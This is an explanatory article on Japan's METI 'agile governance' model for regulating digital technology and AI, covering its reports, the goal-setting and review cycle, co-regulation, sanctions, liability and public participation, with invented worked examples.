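# Agile governance: Japan's model for regulating digital technology and its spread to the G7

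## What agile governance is and why Japan proposed it

Agile governance is a model for regulating digital technology that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed from 2019 onwards. In conventional regulation, a legislature writes detailed rules and officials check whether companies follow them. Under agile governance, the law sets goals such as safety or privacy. Companies, public authorities and citizens then work out how to reach those goals, check the results, and revise both the methods and the goals in repeated cycles. METI set out the model in a series of reports titled *Governance Innovation*, and Japanese officials have since used it in guidance on artificial intelligence (AI).

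### The problem METI saw

Japanese law regulates business largely industry by industry. In the first of its reports, METI (2020) counted more than 240 laws that work in much the same way. A statute defines a type of business and lists what companies in it must do, regulators inspect at fixed intervals, and a regulator or court penalises violations. The ministry accepted that this approach had worked while technology changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders.

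It complained that such rules tend to prescribe the method as well as the aim. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, ordinary plants must stop production every year for a safety inspection. Such inspection rules are often written for people who look at equipment and tap it with hammers, but sensors can monitor a plant continuously and detect faults too slight for a person to notice. The Installment Sales Act limited credit card lending by a uniform formula based on factors such as income and household size, though lenders had begun to estimate creditworthiness from a customer's purchase history.

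Digital services also cut across the industries that the statutes describe. METI (2022) gave the example of "mobility as a service", in which one app plans and sells a journey by train, bus and taxi. The app involves transport, payments, radio communication and personal data, and a different part of government oversees each.

Noriyuki Yanagawa, the economist who chaired METI's study group, argued in the preface to METI's first report that companies increasingly know more than the state about their own activities, and that officials outside a company cannot easily control its software with laws written in ordinary language. The report gives the example of Volkswagen, whose software lowered emissions during official tests. The authorities missed this for about six years.

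Hiroki Habuka, the METI official who led the drafting, used delivery drones to explain the case for agile governance in the Governance Matters interview *Governance for Society 5.0*. If tens of thousands of autonomous drones deliver goods, no legislator can prescribe the algorithm in each one, and detailed technical standards would soon be out of date. If two drones collide and fall on a pedestrian, the cause may be the way their algorithms interacted rather than a fault in either one. Punishing somebody might then do little to prevent the next accident, and the prospect of punishment gives companies a reason to hide what went wrong.

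These are illustrations, and METI did not measure how often outdated rules had kept out a better technology, or at what cost. Ordinary law reform was also addressing two of its examples. Since 2017, gas plants with advanced sensors and risk management have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping, and in March 2020 the cabinet adopted a bill to let card companies use data-based credit checks that the METI minister had certified. So the argument for a whole new model depends mostly on whether Japan can amend statutes one at a time fast enough to keep up. Yanagawa doubted that it could, partly because of a strong Japanese habit of trying to draft laws without any mistakes.

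### Society 5.0 and the legal vocabulary

METI's reports base their picture of the future on Society 5.0, the government's vision of a society that closely joins digital and physical systems to promote growth and solve social problems. The term comes from a 2016 national science and technology plan. METI (2021) explained that this society would be the fifth, after hunter-gatherer, farming, industrial and information societies.

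Its technical basis is the cyber-physical system, in which sensors collect data from the world, software analyses it, and the result acts back on the world. In an information society, for example, a bank's computer stores a customer's loan history and a member of staff decides on the loan, whereas in a cyber-physical system the software can turn the customer down by itself.

Four legal terms recur throughout the debate.

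- **Hard law** means legal duties backed by orders, penalties or liability. The yearly shutdown of gas plants is one.
- **Soft law** means guidelines, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty, such as METI's guidelines for companies on putting Japan's AI principles into practice.
- **A goal-based rule** states the result and leaves the method to the regulated party. Japan's rules on electrical appliances once specified size, shape and materials; they now specify the essential performance that makes a product safe.
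- **Co-regulation** is an arrangement in which law sets duties and the state reviews how companies choose to meet them. The gas plants with permission to run for eight years are an example: they still owe safety inspections, but they qualify by showing officials their own monitoring and risk management.

Goal-based rules can carry heavy penalties, so they are not necessarily soft. In 2020, METI recommended goal-based laws, supported by non-binding guidelines and standards to help companies comply. George Shishido, the study group's vice-chair, wrote in his preface to the METI report that the group was not aiming merely at looser regulation.

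METI wanted the guidelines because it saw weaknesses in goal-based law. Such law gives officials wide discretion and makes it hard for companies to tell what is forbidden. Small firms may lack the expertise to show that they have met a goal, and some companies will do too much while others do too little. Guidelines reduce these problems. But if officials enforce them as law, regulation becomes rigid again, so METI wanted companies to be free to depart from a guideline and explain why.

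METI uses "co-regulation" more loosely than it is defined above. The ministry described the accreditation of "information banks", companies that manage personal data on people's behalf, as joint regulation, although no statute underlies the scheme. An industry federation accredits the companies under principles that a government study group drew up. Because companies can legally stay out of such a scheme, it is a much weaker instrument than the gas-plant arrangement.

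### The study group and its slogan

In June 2019 Japan hosted the G20's trade and digital economy ministers, who declared a need for "governance innovation". METI set up its Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 in light of that declaration, according to the ministry's text in The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2*. The group first met on 27 August 2019. Yanagawa and Shishido both teach at the University of Tokyo, and Shishido is a constitutional lawyer. Habuka, a lawyer who was a deputy director at METI at the time, was project lead for the first report and lead author of the second.

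The group had 13 members at the time of the first report and about two dozen by the second. They were professors of law, economics and engineering, partners in law firms, an auditor, and executives from companies such as the electronics maker NEC. Chizuru Suga, who then headed the World Economic Forum's technology centre in Japan, sat in as an observer. Neither membership list includes a consumer organisation or a trade union, which is odd because much of the model depends on citizens taking part.

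Some of the later arguments were already present at the study group's first meeting. METI's minutes (2019) record the view that a system relying on action after the event would need disincentives as well as rewards. They also record the view that computer code could, in principle, replace legal rules, but only in the statutes that regulate business. On this view, code should not displace the civil law, which embodies values that society has built up over time.

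The group organised its thinking around a slogan: governance *for* innovation, governance *of* innovation and governance *by* innovation.

Governance for innovation means that law should make it easier to introduce useful new services. METI's example is home-sharing. The Hotel Business Act left it unclear whether people could legally rent out spare rooms, and a separate law has explicitly allowed it since 2018.

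METI uses "governance of innovation" to mean controlling the risks of new technology and protecting things like health, privacy, democracy and fair competition. As an example, it cited Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, whose plan for a data-rich district in Toronto collapsed in May 2020 after residents objected to how it would collect and manage their data. In the ministry's view, the company had failed to offer a governance system that people could trust.

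Governance by innovation means using technology to do the governing, as when sensors replace a yearly visit from an inspector.

METI acknowledged that the first two aims conflict, because removing rules to encourage innovation makes new risks harder to control, and adding rules to control those risks hinders innovation. Better monitoring can ease the conflict in a case like the gas plants, where the same sensors improve safety and avoid a shutdown, but it does not remove it where nobody yet knows how to measure the danger.

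When METI consulted the public on *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.3* in 2022, one respondent objected to the order of the slogan, arguing that innovation is a means and should not come first. METI replied that the final goals are people's happiness and liberty. The ministry's definition of governance still includes both maximizing the positive impact of innovation and keeping risks at a level that stakeholders accept, but it does not specify that level.

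### What each report added

The first report, *Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, published on 13 July 2020, contains the diagnosis and proposes moving from detailed rules to goals. "Architecture" here means the design of a system, which on a digital platform determines what users can see and do. METI took the idea that architecture regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Since companies design most of the architecture, METI concluded that they had to help make the rules. The report makes recommendations, and the OECD's policy database classes it as non-binding in its entry *Governance Innovation* (2025).

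*A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance*, the second report, followed on 30 July 2021. It gave the model its name and its cycle of setting goals, designing systems to meet them, and reviewing both. It also extended the approach from law to company management, infrastructure, markets and social norms, and added "governance of governance", which means deciding which combination of these to use for a given problem.

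The second report also revised METI's view of the law's goals. In 2020 METI had defended goal-based law by arguing that the law's ultimate aims, such as safety, privacy and fair competition, would change little even as technology changed. A year later it wrote that the goals themselves keep changing, and that only the highest ones, happiness and liberty, are fixed. Privacy, for instance, had once meant not being watched, and now also meant having others handle one's data properly. This makes the model more demanding. A legislature can write stable goals into a statute and leave the rest to guidelines, but if the goals change, someone with authority also has to keep revising the statute, and slow amendment was the problem METI had started from.

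The third report, *Agile Governance Update*, came out on 8 August 2022, after readers had asked for an overview and more detail on how to run the process. It summarized the model as many parties using an agile method within a layered structure. The layers are shared foundations, such as identity checks and payment systems, that let people rely on a service without examining every part of it. The report also discussed what incentives companies, ministries and citizens would have to take part.

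A fourth report exists, so far only in Japanese. The September 2025 edition of METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025) calls for an "integrated reform of regulation, sanctions and liability", and one of its themes is the difficulty of determining the right answer in advance. This subject matters because the first three reports had left much of the detail on penalties and liability unsettled. The study group had already discussed a complete draft on 21 February 2023, according to the ministry's contractor, Mizuho Research & Technologies (2023). By then Habuka had moved to Kyoto University and was a member of the group.

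### Older sources of the idea

The word "agile" comes from software. In 2001 a group of programmers published the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, which put responding to change above following a plan. Agile teams release a small working version, see how people use it and adjust. METI also compared part of its cycle to Plan-Do-Check-Act, a routine that managers had long used for quality control. The analogy with software is limited because a programmer can usually repair a bad release, but not every harm from a technology can be repaired.

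The World Economic Forum had applied the word to governance before METI did, in a 2018 white paper on agile governance. In its slides *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION ver.2* (2021), METI credited the Forum with stressing participation by many parties and several layers of governance, but said that it had not shown concretely how to put the idea into practice. METI was promoting its own report, which it called one of the most advanced analyses in the world, but the difference it claimed is real, since the Japanese reports propose changes to particular kinds of law.

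METI wrote in 2022 that societies need to tolerate failures, learn from them and update their governance quickly. That is reasonable advice for home-sharing or credit scoring, but it is unclear whether it can work for the most capable AI systems, where harm may occur before societies learn how to prevent it and may be irreversible. It is also unclear whether governments that adopt the language of agility set the binding goals that METI's first report called for, or mainly use it to justify keeping the rules voluntary.

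## How the governance cycle works, step by step

The governance cycle has six steps: analysing conditions and risks, setting goals, designing a system to meet them, operating it, evaluating the results and making improvements. METI expected companies, ministries and operators of shared infrastructure each to run their own cycles, and it also applied the steps to drafting a contract.

The steps form two loops. In the inner loop, people design a system, operate it and evaluate it, and if it has missed its goal, they redesign it without changing the goal. In the outer loop, they return to the analysis of conditions and risks and ask whether the goal is still right. Both loops can run at once, so a company may be repairing a fault while it reconsiders its goal.

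The steps do not always follow this order. In the third report, METI called goal setting the starting point, although analysis comes before it in the cycle. METI also said that people will often move back and forth between steps.

METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022) apply the cycle inside a single company. They are non-binding and use fictional companies as examples. The government later merged them with two sets of AI guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

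### Analysing conditions and risks

Whoever is responsible for a system first studies its surroundings, including laws, markets and physical conditions. In its AI guidelines, METI wanted top management to lead this work and operational staff to carry out or support the analysis. The company needs to know what good and harm the system might do, whether society will accept it, and whether its own staff are skilled enough to run it.

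The public may object to a use of technology even when it is legal. In 2019 IBM released a million facial images taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to METI, IBM had used only pictures whose licences permitted wide reuse, but some Flickr users still objected because they had not consented. One of the imaginary companies in the AI guidelines tries to foresee such reactions by sorting its applications into four groups, ranging from those the public would almost certainly reject, whatever the company said, to those unlikely to harm consumers at all.

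Expertise in AI matters even for a company that buys its AI from another firm. In another of METI's hypothetical examples, a company does not consider how much its staff know about AI until complaints rise, and then finds that they know too little to discuss the system properly with its developer.

The company should end the analysis by deciding whether to stay out of AI, limit itself to uses where the possible harm is minor, or go ahead and manage the risk.

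The most obvious weakness of this step is a lack of information. METI pointed companies to a public database of more than 1,000 AI incidents, but noted that most of the cases reportedly came from lists academics supplied at the start. Companies seldom share near misses, and some may regard the lessons as intellectual property. Sometimes nobody asks about risk. In February 2021, METI officials presented a draft of the second report to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA). According to JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #9* (2021), AI vendors had not managed to explain to their clients why risk assessment was necessary, and the clients were not requesting it.

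### Setting goals

The next task is to list everyone with an interest in the system, work out how it might help or harm each of them, and decide how to balance the benefits against the harms. The result should be a statement of the benefits the system will deliver and the level of risk it must stay within.

METI gave the example of an online platform that connects businesses with consumers. Its operator might aim to match buyers and sellers cheaply, keep competition between the sellers fair, protect consumers' privacy and settle disputes quickly. Such goals often conflict. More detailed personal data can improve a service but also put privacy at greater risk. If one company holds all the data, the service may become more convenient, but the company may become too dominant.

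In METI's design, a legal goal is a minimum that every system covered by the law must reach, and a company may set higher goals for itself. The company can therefore revise its own goals whenever it likes, but not the legal ones.

METI told companies to determine the best balance among stakeholders without saying whose view should prevail when they disagree. It also accepted that many goals are hard to quantify. This is a serious problem for the rest of the cycle, because it may never be clear whether a company has missed a goal such as "respect privacy". The AI guidelines leave a further gap, because a company that judges its own potential harm to be minor may set no goals at all, as long as it is prepared to explain why.

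### Designing the system

"System" here covers technology, organisation and rules. Before anyone designs the details, somebody has to divide the work of governance among the law, companies, markets and shared infrastructure. METI calls this step "governance of governance". In one arrangement METI suggested, the law sets the level companies must reach, companies choose how to reach it, and customers and communities keep rating the results. METI would often leave low-risk technologies to the market, but it accepted that the law might have to prescribe the details for nuclear power plants.

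Designers then turn each goal into specific measures. To protect privacy on the platform, engineers build in data protection from the planning stage, and the company appoints a chief privacy officer. The company also designs its ranking algorithm to treat sellers fairly and publishes the main factors behind the rankings. For AI-controlled construction machines, METI described an area that people must not enter. The machine stops if sensors detect someone there.

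Design is difficult when a service depends on parts that its provider does not control. A travel app may rely on one company to check identities and another to take payments. METI proposed governing each function separately, so that a provider answers for its own part and can trust the others. But the combination may fail even when each part works properly, as in Habuka's example of the colliding drones. METI therefore wanted the combinations reviewed too, and thought this would require specialised public bodies that include outside experts and stakeholders.

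### Operating the system and explaining it to outsiders

While the system is running, its operator monitors it and keeps a record of sensor readings, activity logs and complaints that people can check later when something goes wrong. METI gave most of this work to companies because they hold most of the data.

Many Japanese companies were not ready for the real-time monitoring METI wanted, and METI acknowledged that they had made limited progress. Departments within a company often used separate IT systems, customised so heavily that they had become black boxes, and the company could not combine its own data.

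The operator also has to account for the system to the people it may affect. METI wanted it to disclose:

- the goals and how the system is designed to meet them
- the risks
- who runs the system and how
- the results
- what people can do if it harms them

The explanation has to be understandable. METI suggested using simulations or videos instead of long terms of service or fragments of source code. It did not expect companies to reveal trade secrets.

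METI called this approach "comply and explain". Japan's Corporate Governance Code, a set of principles for listed companies, had used "comply or explain", under which a company may depart from a principle if it gives its reasons. Companies avoided explaining. METI cited a survey in which half of the responding companies said they were considering complying as far as possible rather than explaining, and 28% said they complied only formally, with some measures not really in place. Requiring both means companies can no longer avoid explaining by complying, but a company that complies only formally can also give an explanation that doesn't reflect what it does.

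People who suffer harm should be able to seek redress. METI listed the operator's own complaints service, a neutral mediator and the courts as options, preferably with online procedures.

The cycle should also use information from outside. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, discussed the model with Habuka and others at a roundtable for the Japanese law magazine NBL (2021). Tang argued that anyone who suffers under a system is qualified to describe what is wrong with it, even if they represent nobody else. Such reports can inform the evaluation and the risk analysis, while officials and elected politicians still decide on the remedy. In Taiwan, if a petition collects 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the government must respond within another 60. METI's description of its cycle has no comparable deadlines.

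### Evaluating and improving

Evaluators compare the record of operation with the goal and report whether the system has met it. METI wanted companies to give this job to people who had not designed or operated the system, and to consider asking customers, business partners and experts as well. Methods range from a company checking itself to an outside body certifying the result.

An evaluation is useful only if the company acts on it. METI discussed the case of Facebook, where a former employee disclosed internal documents in 2021. The company's own research had found that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide worse, and 17% said it made eating disorders worse. Critics said that the company had taken no countermeasures. The inner loop had stopped at evaluation. The cycle itself doesn't force a company to act on what it finds, so the pressure has to come from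 customers, investors, regulators or the threat of penalties.

Improvement means finding the cause of the failure, changing the technology, rules or organisation, and reporting the changes to the authorities. The change may introduce a new fault, so a checklist in the AI guidelines covers whether the developer has kept earlier versions of a model to restore if necessary, and whether a new version performs significantly worse than the old. It also covers whether the operator can switch to a process that does not use AI.

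### What sets off the outer loop

A missed goal sets off the inner loop, but the outer loop may be needed even when the system is meeting every goal. New technology, changes in the law, shifts in public attitudes or lessons from operating the system can make a goal out of date. METI recommended reviewing goals periodically or as conditions require, but set no numerical trigger. One imaginary company in the AI guidelines regularly studies incidents at home and in other industries so that it can change its goals before it has an incident of its own.

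The outer loop in METI's diagram looked to Tang about twice as long as the inner one. Tang told NBL that the difference should be far greater. In Tang's view, the inner loop should run almost daily, or every second where software allows, while the people setting goals should look generations ahead.

This is hard to reconcile with METI's earlier statement that goals change constantly. The third report partly resolves the conflict. It explains that the values in the constitution change slowly, through long public deliberation, while the fast cycles belong to particular services, such as a network of delivery drones. But many rules fall between these two levels. A legal limit on accidents, for example, should be open to change within a generation, but not every day.

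An organisation can also abuse the outer loop by declaring a target out of date after missing it. METI wanted stakeholders to take part in any update to the evaluation criteria, but this helps only if they have enough information and influence to object.

### Cycles inside other cycles

A company's cycle runs inside larger ones. In METI's model, companies revise their own rules, industry bodies revise standards and guidelines, and the government revises laws, with data passing between them. A new law changes a company's operating conditions and may lead it to reconsider its goals. Accident figures from companies help the government judge whether the law is working.

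The industry level matters because an accident that looks like bad luck to one operator may be part of a wider pattern. METI suggested that insurers or a certification body could collect reports of accidents and near misses from many companies. At the state level, officials identify the risks that need regulation, set policy goals and write rules. They then use the data to check whether the rules are working and whether a law is still a better tool than a guideline or a voluntary standard.

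These cycles run at different speeds. A company can change its software in a day, while changing a statute may take years. A Japanese participant in the NBL roundtable said that Japan changes its regulations much more slowly than Taiwan. Tang explained that Taiwan's statutes often leave details to regulations, which officials can revise more quickly while the statute continues to protect basic rights.

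Another difficulty is that every company may meet its own goals while the total harm grows, because there are more companies or each has become bigger.

### A worked example: delivery robots

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements, and the transport ministry has set a legal limit of 2 collisions with pedestrians per 100,000 km (all figures in this example are invented). After studying its routes and consulting residents, the company sets itself a stricter goal of 1. A limit above zero fits METI's argument that automated vehicles might reduce the total number of traffic accidents but still cause some at a predictable rate.

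| Quarter | Distance driven | Collisions | Collisions per 100,000 km | Company's goal | Legal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 km | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 500,000 km | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5,000,000 km | 40 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 5,000,000 km | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first quarter the robots miss both targets, which starts the inner loop, where the company changes its methods but keeps its goal. Nine of the 14 logged collisions happened at dusk, as people stepped out of shops. Engineers fit better sensors and slow the robots near doorways, and the manager puts a second person in the control room each evening. In the second quarter the rate falls to 0.8, below both limits.

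With only 4 collisions in the quarter, the company can be fairly confident that its true rate is below the legal ceiling. At the ceiling, it would expect 10 collisions over this distance and, assuming that collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, would see 4 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The quarter is weak evidence that the company has met its own goal, which corresponds to 5 collisions, because robots with exactly that rate would produce 4 or fewer about 44% of the time.

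By the sixth quarter the service is ten times as large. The collision rate has not changed, and the original goal does not distinguish collisions by severity, so an evaluator in the inner loop would find nothing wrong. But there are now 40 collisions a quarter, and complaints and hospital reports show that 12 of them injured someone, usually an older or blind pedestrian. Residents had accepted a few harmless bumps, but they do not accept these injuries.

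This requires the outer loop, because the company can tighten its own goal but only the ministry can change the ceiling. After consulting residents, disability groups and operators, the ministry lowers the ceiling to 0.5 collisions per 100,000 km and adds a separate limit of 0.1 injuries per 100,000 km. At the company's current size, that allows 25 collisions and 5 injuries a quarter. The company is now well over both limits, although its performance has not worsened, so the inner loop starts again. The company adopts the new ceiling as its goal, gives the robots a warning sound and withdraws them from the narrowest pavements. In the eighth quarter it records 20 collisions and 4 injuries.

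### The comparison with plan-do-check-act

The inner loop of the cycle resembles plan-do-check-act. METI matched the two step by step, with system design as "plan", operation as "do", evaluation as "check" and improvement as "act". It claimed to add the continuing review of risks and goals, and the duty to account to outsiders.

As METI itself pointed out, reviewing goals is already part of ISO 27001, an international standard for information security under which organisations reassess their risks as conditions change and update their objectives when necessary. METI's proposal is more distinctive in applying this kind of review to laws and other public rules, and in making everyone who runs a cycle answer to the people it affects.

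### What the cycle takes for granted

The steps of the cycle depend on at least four assumptions: people can observe the harm, they can correct their errors, the parties report truthfully, and someone has the authority to change the goal. METI did not set these assumptions out as a list.

A collision with a robot is easy to observe, but rare disasters are much harder to manage this way. If the ministry also set a ceiling of one death per 100 million km, the original fleet, driving 2 million km a year, would need 50 years to cover that distance, so the company would learn almost nothing by waiting for results. Other harms are common but hidden. METI noted that ordinary users can judge a service's interface but often cannot judge its algorithms or what happens to their data.

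The cycle also requires that errors can be corrected. A company can recall its robots but cannot always undo an injury they caused. METI's exception for nuclear plants implies that learning from failure is unsuitable when a single failure could be catastrophic. METI did not explain how to decide which other technologies should be excepted, which matters a great deal for advanced AI.

Truthful reporting is essential because the company counts most of the incidents itself. If the robot operator had reclassified ten of its first 14 collisions as "minor contacts", it could have reported the same improvement without fitting any sensors. Participants in the JDLA session observed that transparency fails if somebody at the centre of a company covers up wrongdoing. They concluded that penalties and whistleblower protection should make disclosure less risky than concealment.

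Finally, somebody must have the power to change the goal. METI asked every participant to review its own goals and increasingly saw the government as a facilitator, but bringing people together for a discussion does not change a legal limit. The ministry in the example could lower the limit because the law had given it that power. If parliament had written the figure into a statute, 12 injuries a quarter would have remained legal until parliament amended it.

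## Who writes, monitors and enforces the rules in METI's design

METI's first two reports divide regulation into rule-making, monitoring and enforcement, and give companies a large role in each. Habuka described the government as facilitating rule-making by many parties, and companies as designing rules rather than passively following them. Some tasks would remain with the state alone. Parliament would enact the goals, officials could withdraw a company's permission to operate, and prosecutors and courts would deal with violations.

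### From a legal goal to a working rule

In an appendix to the first report, METI applied its design to self-driving cars. Japan's safety guidelines of September 2018 set the goal that such a car must cause no "reasonably predictable and preventable accident" in the conditions its makers designed it for. They add ten requirements, such as fitting a data recorder, protecting the car against hackers and informing its users. All ten are qualitative, which METI approved of because it let manufacturers combine technologies as they liked.

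In 2021 METI added that a legal goal should apply to a function and its risks, not to an industry. For a car, this would mean breaking down what a human driver does, such as watching the road, and asking how a machine could do each part safely.

An engineer cannot program a car from the words "reasonably predictable", so METI proposed guidelines and standards to connect the statute to the software. It suggested publishing some of these as software, such as development tools with compliance code that a company could build into its product, and interfaces that would automatically collect the data the company needs to show compliance.

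The companies that design the systems would have the central role in drafting the rules, with users, engineers, academics and experts in law and auditing also taking part. The government might only prepare the agenda, without attending every meeting. METI saw advantages in both public and private drafting. Standards issued by the government are easier to tie to law and enforce, while companies know the practical problems and can respond faster.

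Government rules and private standards can be combined. For electrical appliances, a ministerial ordinance states the required performance, the private sector writes detailed standards, and the government checks and announces them. Companies then use the standards to judge whether they have met the ordinance. Japan's banking and money-lending laws go further and provide for certified self-regulatory organisations.

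The study group also discussed a more general structure with three tiers of law. The first would be civil and criminal law. The second would be regulatory statutes that state the interests to protect and rely on a shared technical design for the details, much as the Corporation Tax Act relies on accepted accounting standards. The third would be extra rules for particular sectors or very powerful companies, possibly including agreements that the government negotiates with them.

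### Checking that a company meets the goal

The manufacturer assesses itself first. When a rule sets a goal instead of listing steps that an inspector can check, the manufacturer has to show that the design it chose works.

METI would match the amount of outside checking to the trust required. The options range from a self-check, through peer review and internal audit, to a full external audit. A self-check could be enough if it satisfied the people affected, but METI preferred an outside checker when a regulator had to rely on the result. It did not say who would choose the type of check if a company and its critics disagreed.

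An assurance engagement, such as an audit, also requires suitable criteria and sufficient evidence, according to accountants' guidance that METI cited. An auditor can establish that a car records its speed or that a fleet's crash rate is below a published figure, but cannot establish whether the manufacturer prevented every "reasonably" preventable accident until somebody defines "reasonably". The non-binding standards would therefore determine much of what the binding goal means in practice.

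Between audits, cars would send data continuously. Regulators could connect to a company's systems and check the data when needed instead of waiting for an annual report. METI took this idea largely from finance, where companies and supervisors were already experimenting with such tools. In 2021, it acknowledged that their full-scale use was still in the future.

METI recognised that constant access to detailed data could turn into government surveillance and threaten privacy and commercial freedom. It also saw a danger in software that enforces rules by making violations impossible. If nobody can break a rule, people may forget it exists, and no case will arise in which a court could judge whether the rule is sensible. METI wanted such rules, at a minimum, to be transparent and open to periodic review.

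Some traditional controls remain. Under legal changes in 2019, car makers need the transport minister's permission before sending out certain software updates that modify a vehicle. METI praised this too, although approving each program in advance is close to the kind of regulation it generally wanted to move away from.

As part of the governance cycle, experts in business, technology, law and policy would regularly evaluate the results of monitoring. METI said the purpose was not necessarily to criticise companies. If a company disputed a rule during enforcement, METI also wanted the courts to hear from experts and decide whether the rule needed review.

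### Two companies after an accident

Suppose cars from two manufacturers each kill a pedestrian, and neither company can immediately explain why. Company A reports the accident, hands over its data and improves its software. Company B withholds its data and waits.

Under Japanese law as METI described it in 2020, both had reason to behave like Company B. Prosecutors could charge individual engineers with professional negligence resulting in death, so handing over evidence was risky. Or the investigation might be so difficult that criminal law had no effect.

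METI wanted a specialist committee to investigate serious accidents, focusing on their causes and how to prevent them. The United States already had a similar body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in aviation and automated driving tests. To obtain companies' data, METI proposed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors postpone a criminal case while a company keeps certain promises. A company could avoid punishment if it had taken adequate precautions beforehand, reported the accident, cooperated with investigators and promised any necessary improvements.

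This would have required substantial changes to Japanese law. The existing plea-bargaining system was used to collect evidence, not as an alternative to punishment. Prosecutors could decline to indict, but had difficulty supervising a company afterwards. The law also did not make a company criminally liable alongside its staff for an accident caused by its product, so there was no corporate charge to defer. METI also wanted published guidelines on how prosecutors use their discretion, compensation for victims, and a procedure for dealing with the public's desire for punishment.

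For Company B, METI suggested fines based on turnover, wider criminal liability for companies, and certificates that a company would need for some operations and would lose if convicted. It said the penalties should be serious enough to endanger the company, because otherwise it would not spend a proportionate amount on prevention. The first report had also proposed publicising violations and excluding offenders from public contracts, measures that can hurt a foreign company even when Japanese authorities cannot otherwise reach it.

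METI would waive or greatly reduce these sanctions for a company that:

- detected the problem itself
- reported it voluntarily
- cooperated with the investigation
- took effective steps to prevent a recurrence

It also suggested paying whistleblowers in certain areas, as the United States does.

The proposals depend on one another. Suppose a company discovers that it has committed a violation carrying a fine of 1 billion yen, and believes there is a 20% chance that the authorities will find out. Its expected fine if it keeps quiet is 200 million yen, so if it cares only about the fine, it will report the violation only if doing so reduces the fine by more than 80%. If whistleblower rewards raise the chance of detection to 50%, any reduction of more than 50% is enough.

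Leniency therefore works best when the authorities can discover violations without the company's help, which METI thought was becoming harder. A company that expects a very large penalty discount also has less reason to prevent violations. METI's main safeguard against this was to treat companies that had invested in detection and prevention much better than those that had not.

### Who pays for the harm

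The pedestrians' families need compensation whether or not the company cooperated. Under ordinary Japanese civil law they would have to show negligence, but METI recognised that it might be unclear whose negligence had caused an accident involving AI. In 2020 it said that society as a whole should share the risk, through insurance or other measures.

A year later METI went further and favoured strict liability, under which the provider pays for the harm even if it was not at fault and its product had no defect. Under Japan's Product Liability Act, victims already do not have to prove fault, but the Act does not cover data or algorithms as such. It also requires a defect, which fits poorly with a system that will cause some accidents even when it works as intended.

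METI's argument for strict liability is economic. Suppose a fleet causes 50 million yen of harm a year, and new sensors costing 10 million yen a year would prevent 20 million yen of it (again, invented figures). A manufacturer that must pay for all the harm will buy the sensors. If it is liable only for negligence, it may leave them out if it expects a court to find its existing equipment adequate. Strict liability would not give it a reason to spend 30 million yen to prevent the same 20 million yen of harm. The manufacturer can add the remaining damages to the price of its cars, so buyers also take them into account.

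METI then proposed an exception to strict liability. It distinguished risks, whose probability people can calculate, from "uncertainty", where they cannot. It argued that strict liability without exceptions would discourage innovation, because even leading specialists cannot anticipate some events. METI's footnote on this point cites Google's response to a European consultation on AI, and Google had an interest in such an exception.

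In cases of uncertainty, the authorities would not immediately pursue a company that had properly accounted for what happened. They would also waive sanctions if it had taken sufficient precautions, reported promptly, cooperated and improved its product. METI did not make clear whether the exception would cover compensation as well as punishment. If it did, victims would lose their claim to compensation from the company in the cases where it least understood its product.

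To protect them, METI suggested insurance and public compensation, possibly modelled on schemes for people harmed by the side effects of medicines. It accepted that insurance could make companies careless and might not work for uncertain events, because insurers cannot reliably set premiums for them. That leaves public compensation in those cases, but METI did not say who would fund it.

Companies would also have a reason to describe ordinary risks as uncertain. METI acknowledged that careless behaviour and regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they regulate, might be problems at first. It expected the boundary between ordinary and uncertain risks to become clearer as cases accumulated. That is plausible for minor collisions, but much less so for rare disasters, which would provide few cases.

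### Whether binding law is still needed

In its first report, METI wrote that "adequately effective penalties and liabilities need to be in place" to make companies comply. In 2021, it said that large digital platforms had little incentive to address their power over users "unless legal sanctions or fatal reputational damage are possibilities".

The second report is not entirely consistent about the role of hard law and the courts. METI expected rapid cycles to create "difficulties in employing approaches such as hard laws and judicial scrutiny". Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University legal scholar and member of the study group, wrote in a signed column in the report on the future of the rule of law that "the importance of hard laws and judicial judgment will not be undermined". But he predicted in the same sentence that "soft laws more than hard laws, and coordinated enforcement more than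 judicial judgment" would become the dominant legal devices.

These statements are compatible if binding law supplies the goals and penalties while most day-to-day regulation happens through guidelines and settlements. But when a company settles with a prosecutor, no judge explains what the goal required, so other companies learn less from the case. METI wanted authorities to compensate by publishing the policies behind each goal, along with codes of conduct and procedural rules. Inatani likewise called for strong accountability and procedural guarantees to prevent officials from using their power arbitrarily.

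Some parts of the design are also easier to introduce than others. A ministry can publish guidelines on its own, but turnover-based fines, deferred prosecution and a general rule of strict liability would need legislation. If the government introduced only the guidelines, companies would gain the flexibility METI wanted without facing the penalties meant to stop them from abusing it.

### What users and civil society get

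METI wanted users and consumer organisations to help write standards, but it gave companies the main role in drafting them. Its proposals did not reserve seats for consumer groups or offer them money to hire engineers.

METI cited Decidim, an online platform used by the city of Barcelona, as an example of public participation. Anyone with an account can make proposals and join discussions, while registered citizens vote on local investment projects. Writing a technical standard for automated braking takes far more expertise than deciding how to spend part of a city's budget, and a manufacturer can pay staff to attend every meeting.

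By 2022, METI had acknowledged that public comments and requests for official documents had too little effect on the administration, and that ordinary people had little influence over companies as shareholders or consumers.

To improve the information available, METI would require companies to disclose certain important matters, but not every fact, because of the cost. In 2021 it suggested that neutral organisations could check the accuracy of disclosures on behalf of users.

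Information is of little use to people who have no alternative, and METI doubted that users freely consent when a dominant platform sets the terms. It therefore supported stronger enforcement of competition law and a right for users to move their data to another service. It also wanted essential services to let users adjust the terms, so that they would not have to accept everything or go without the service.

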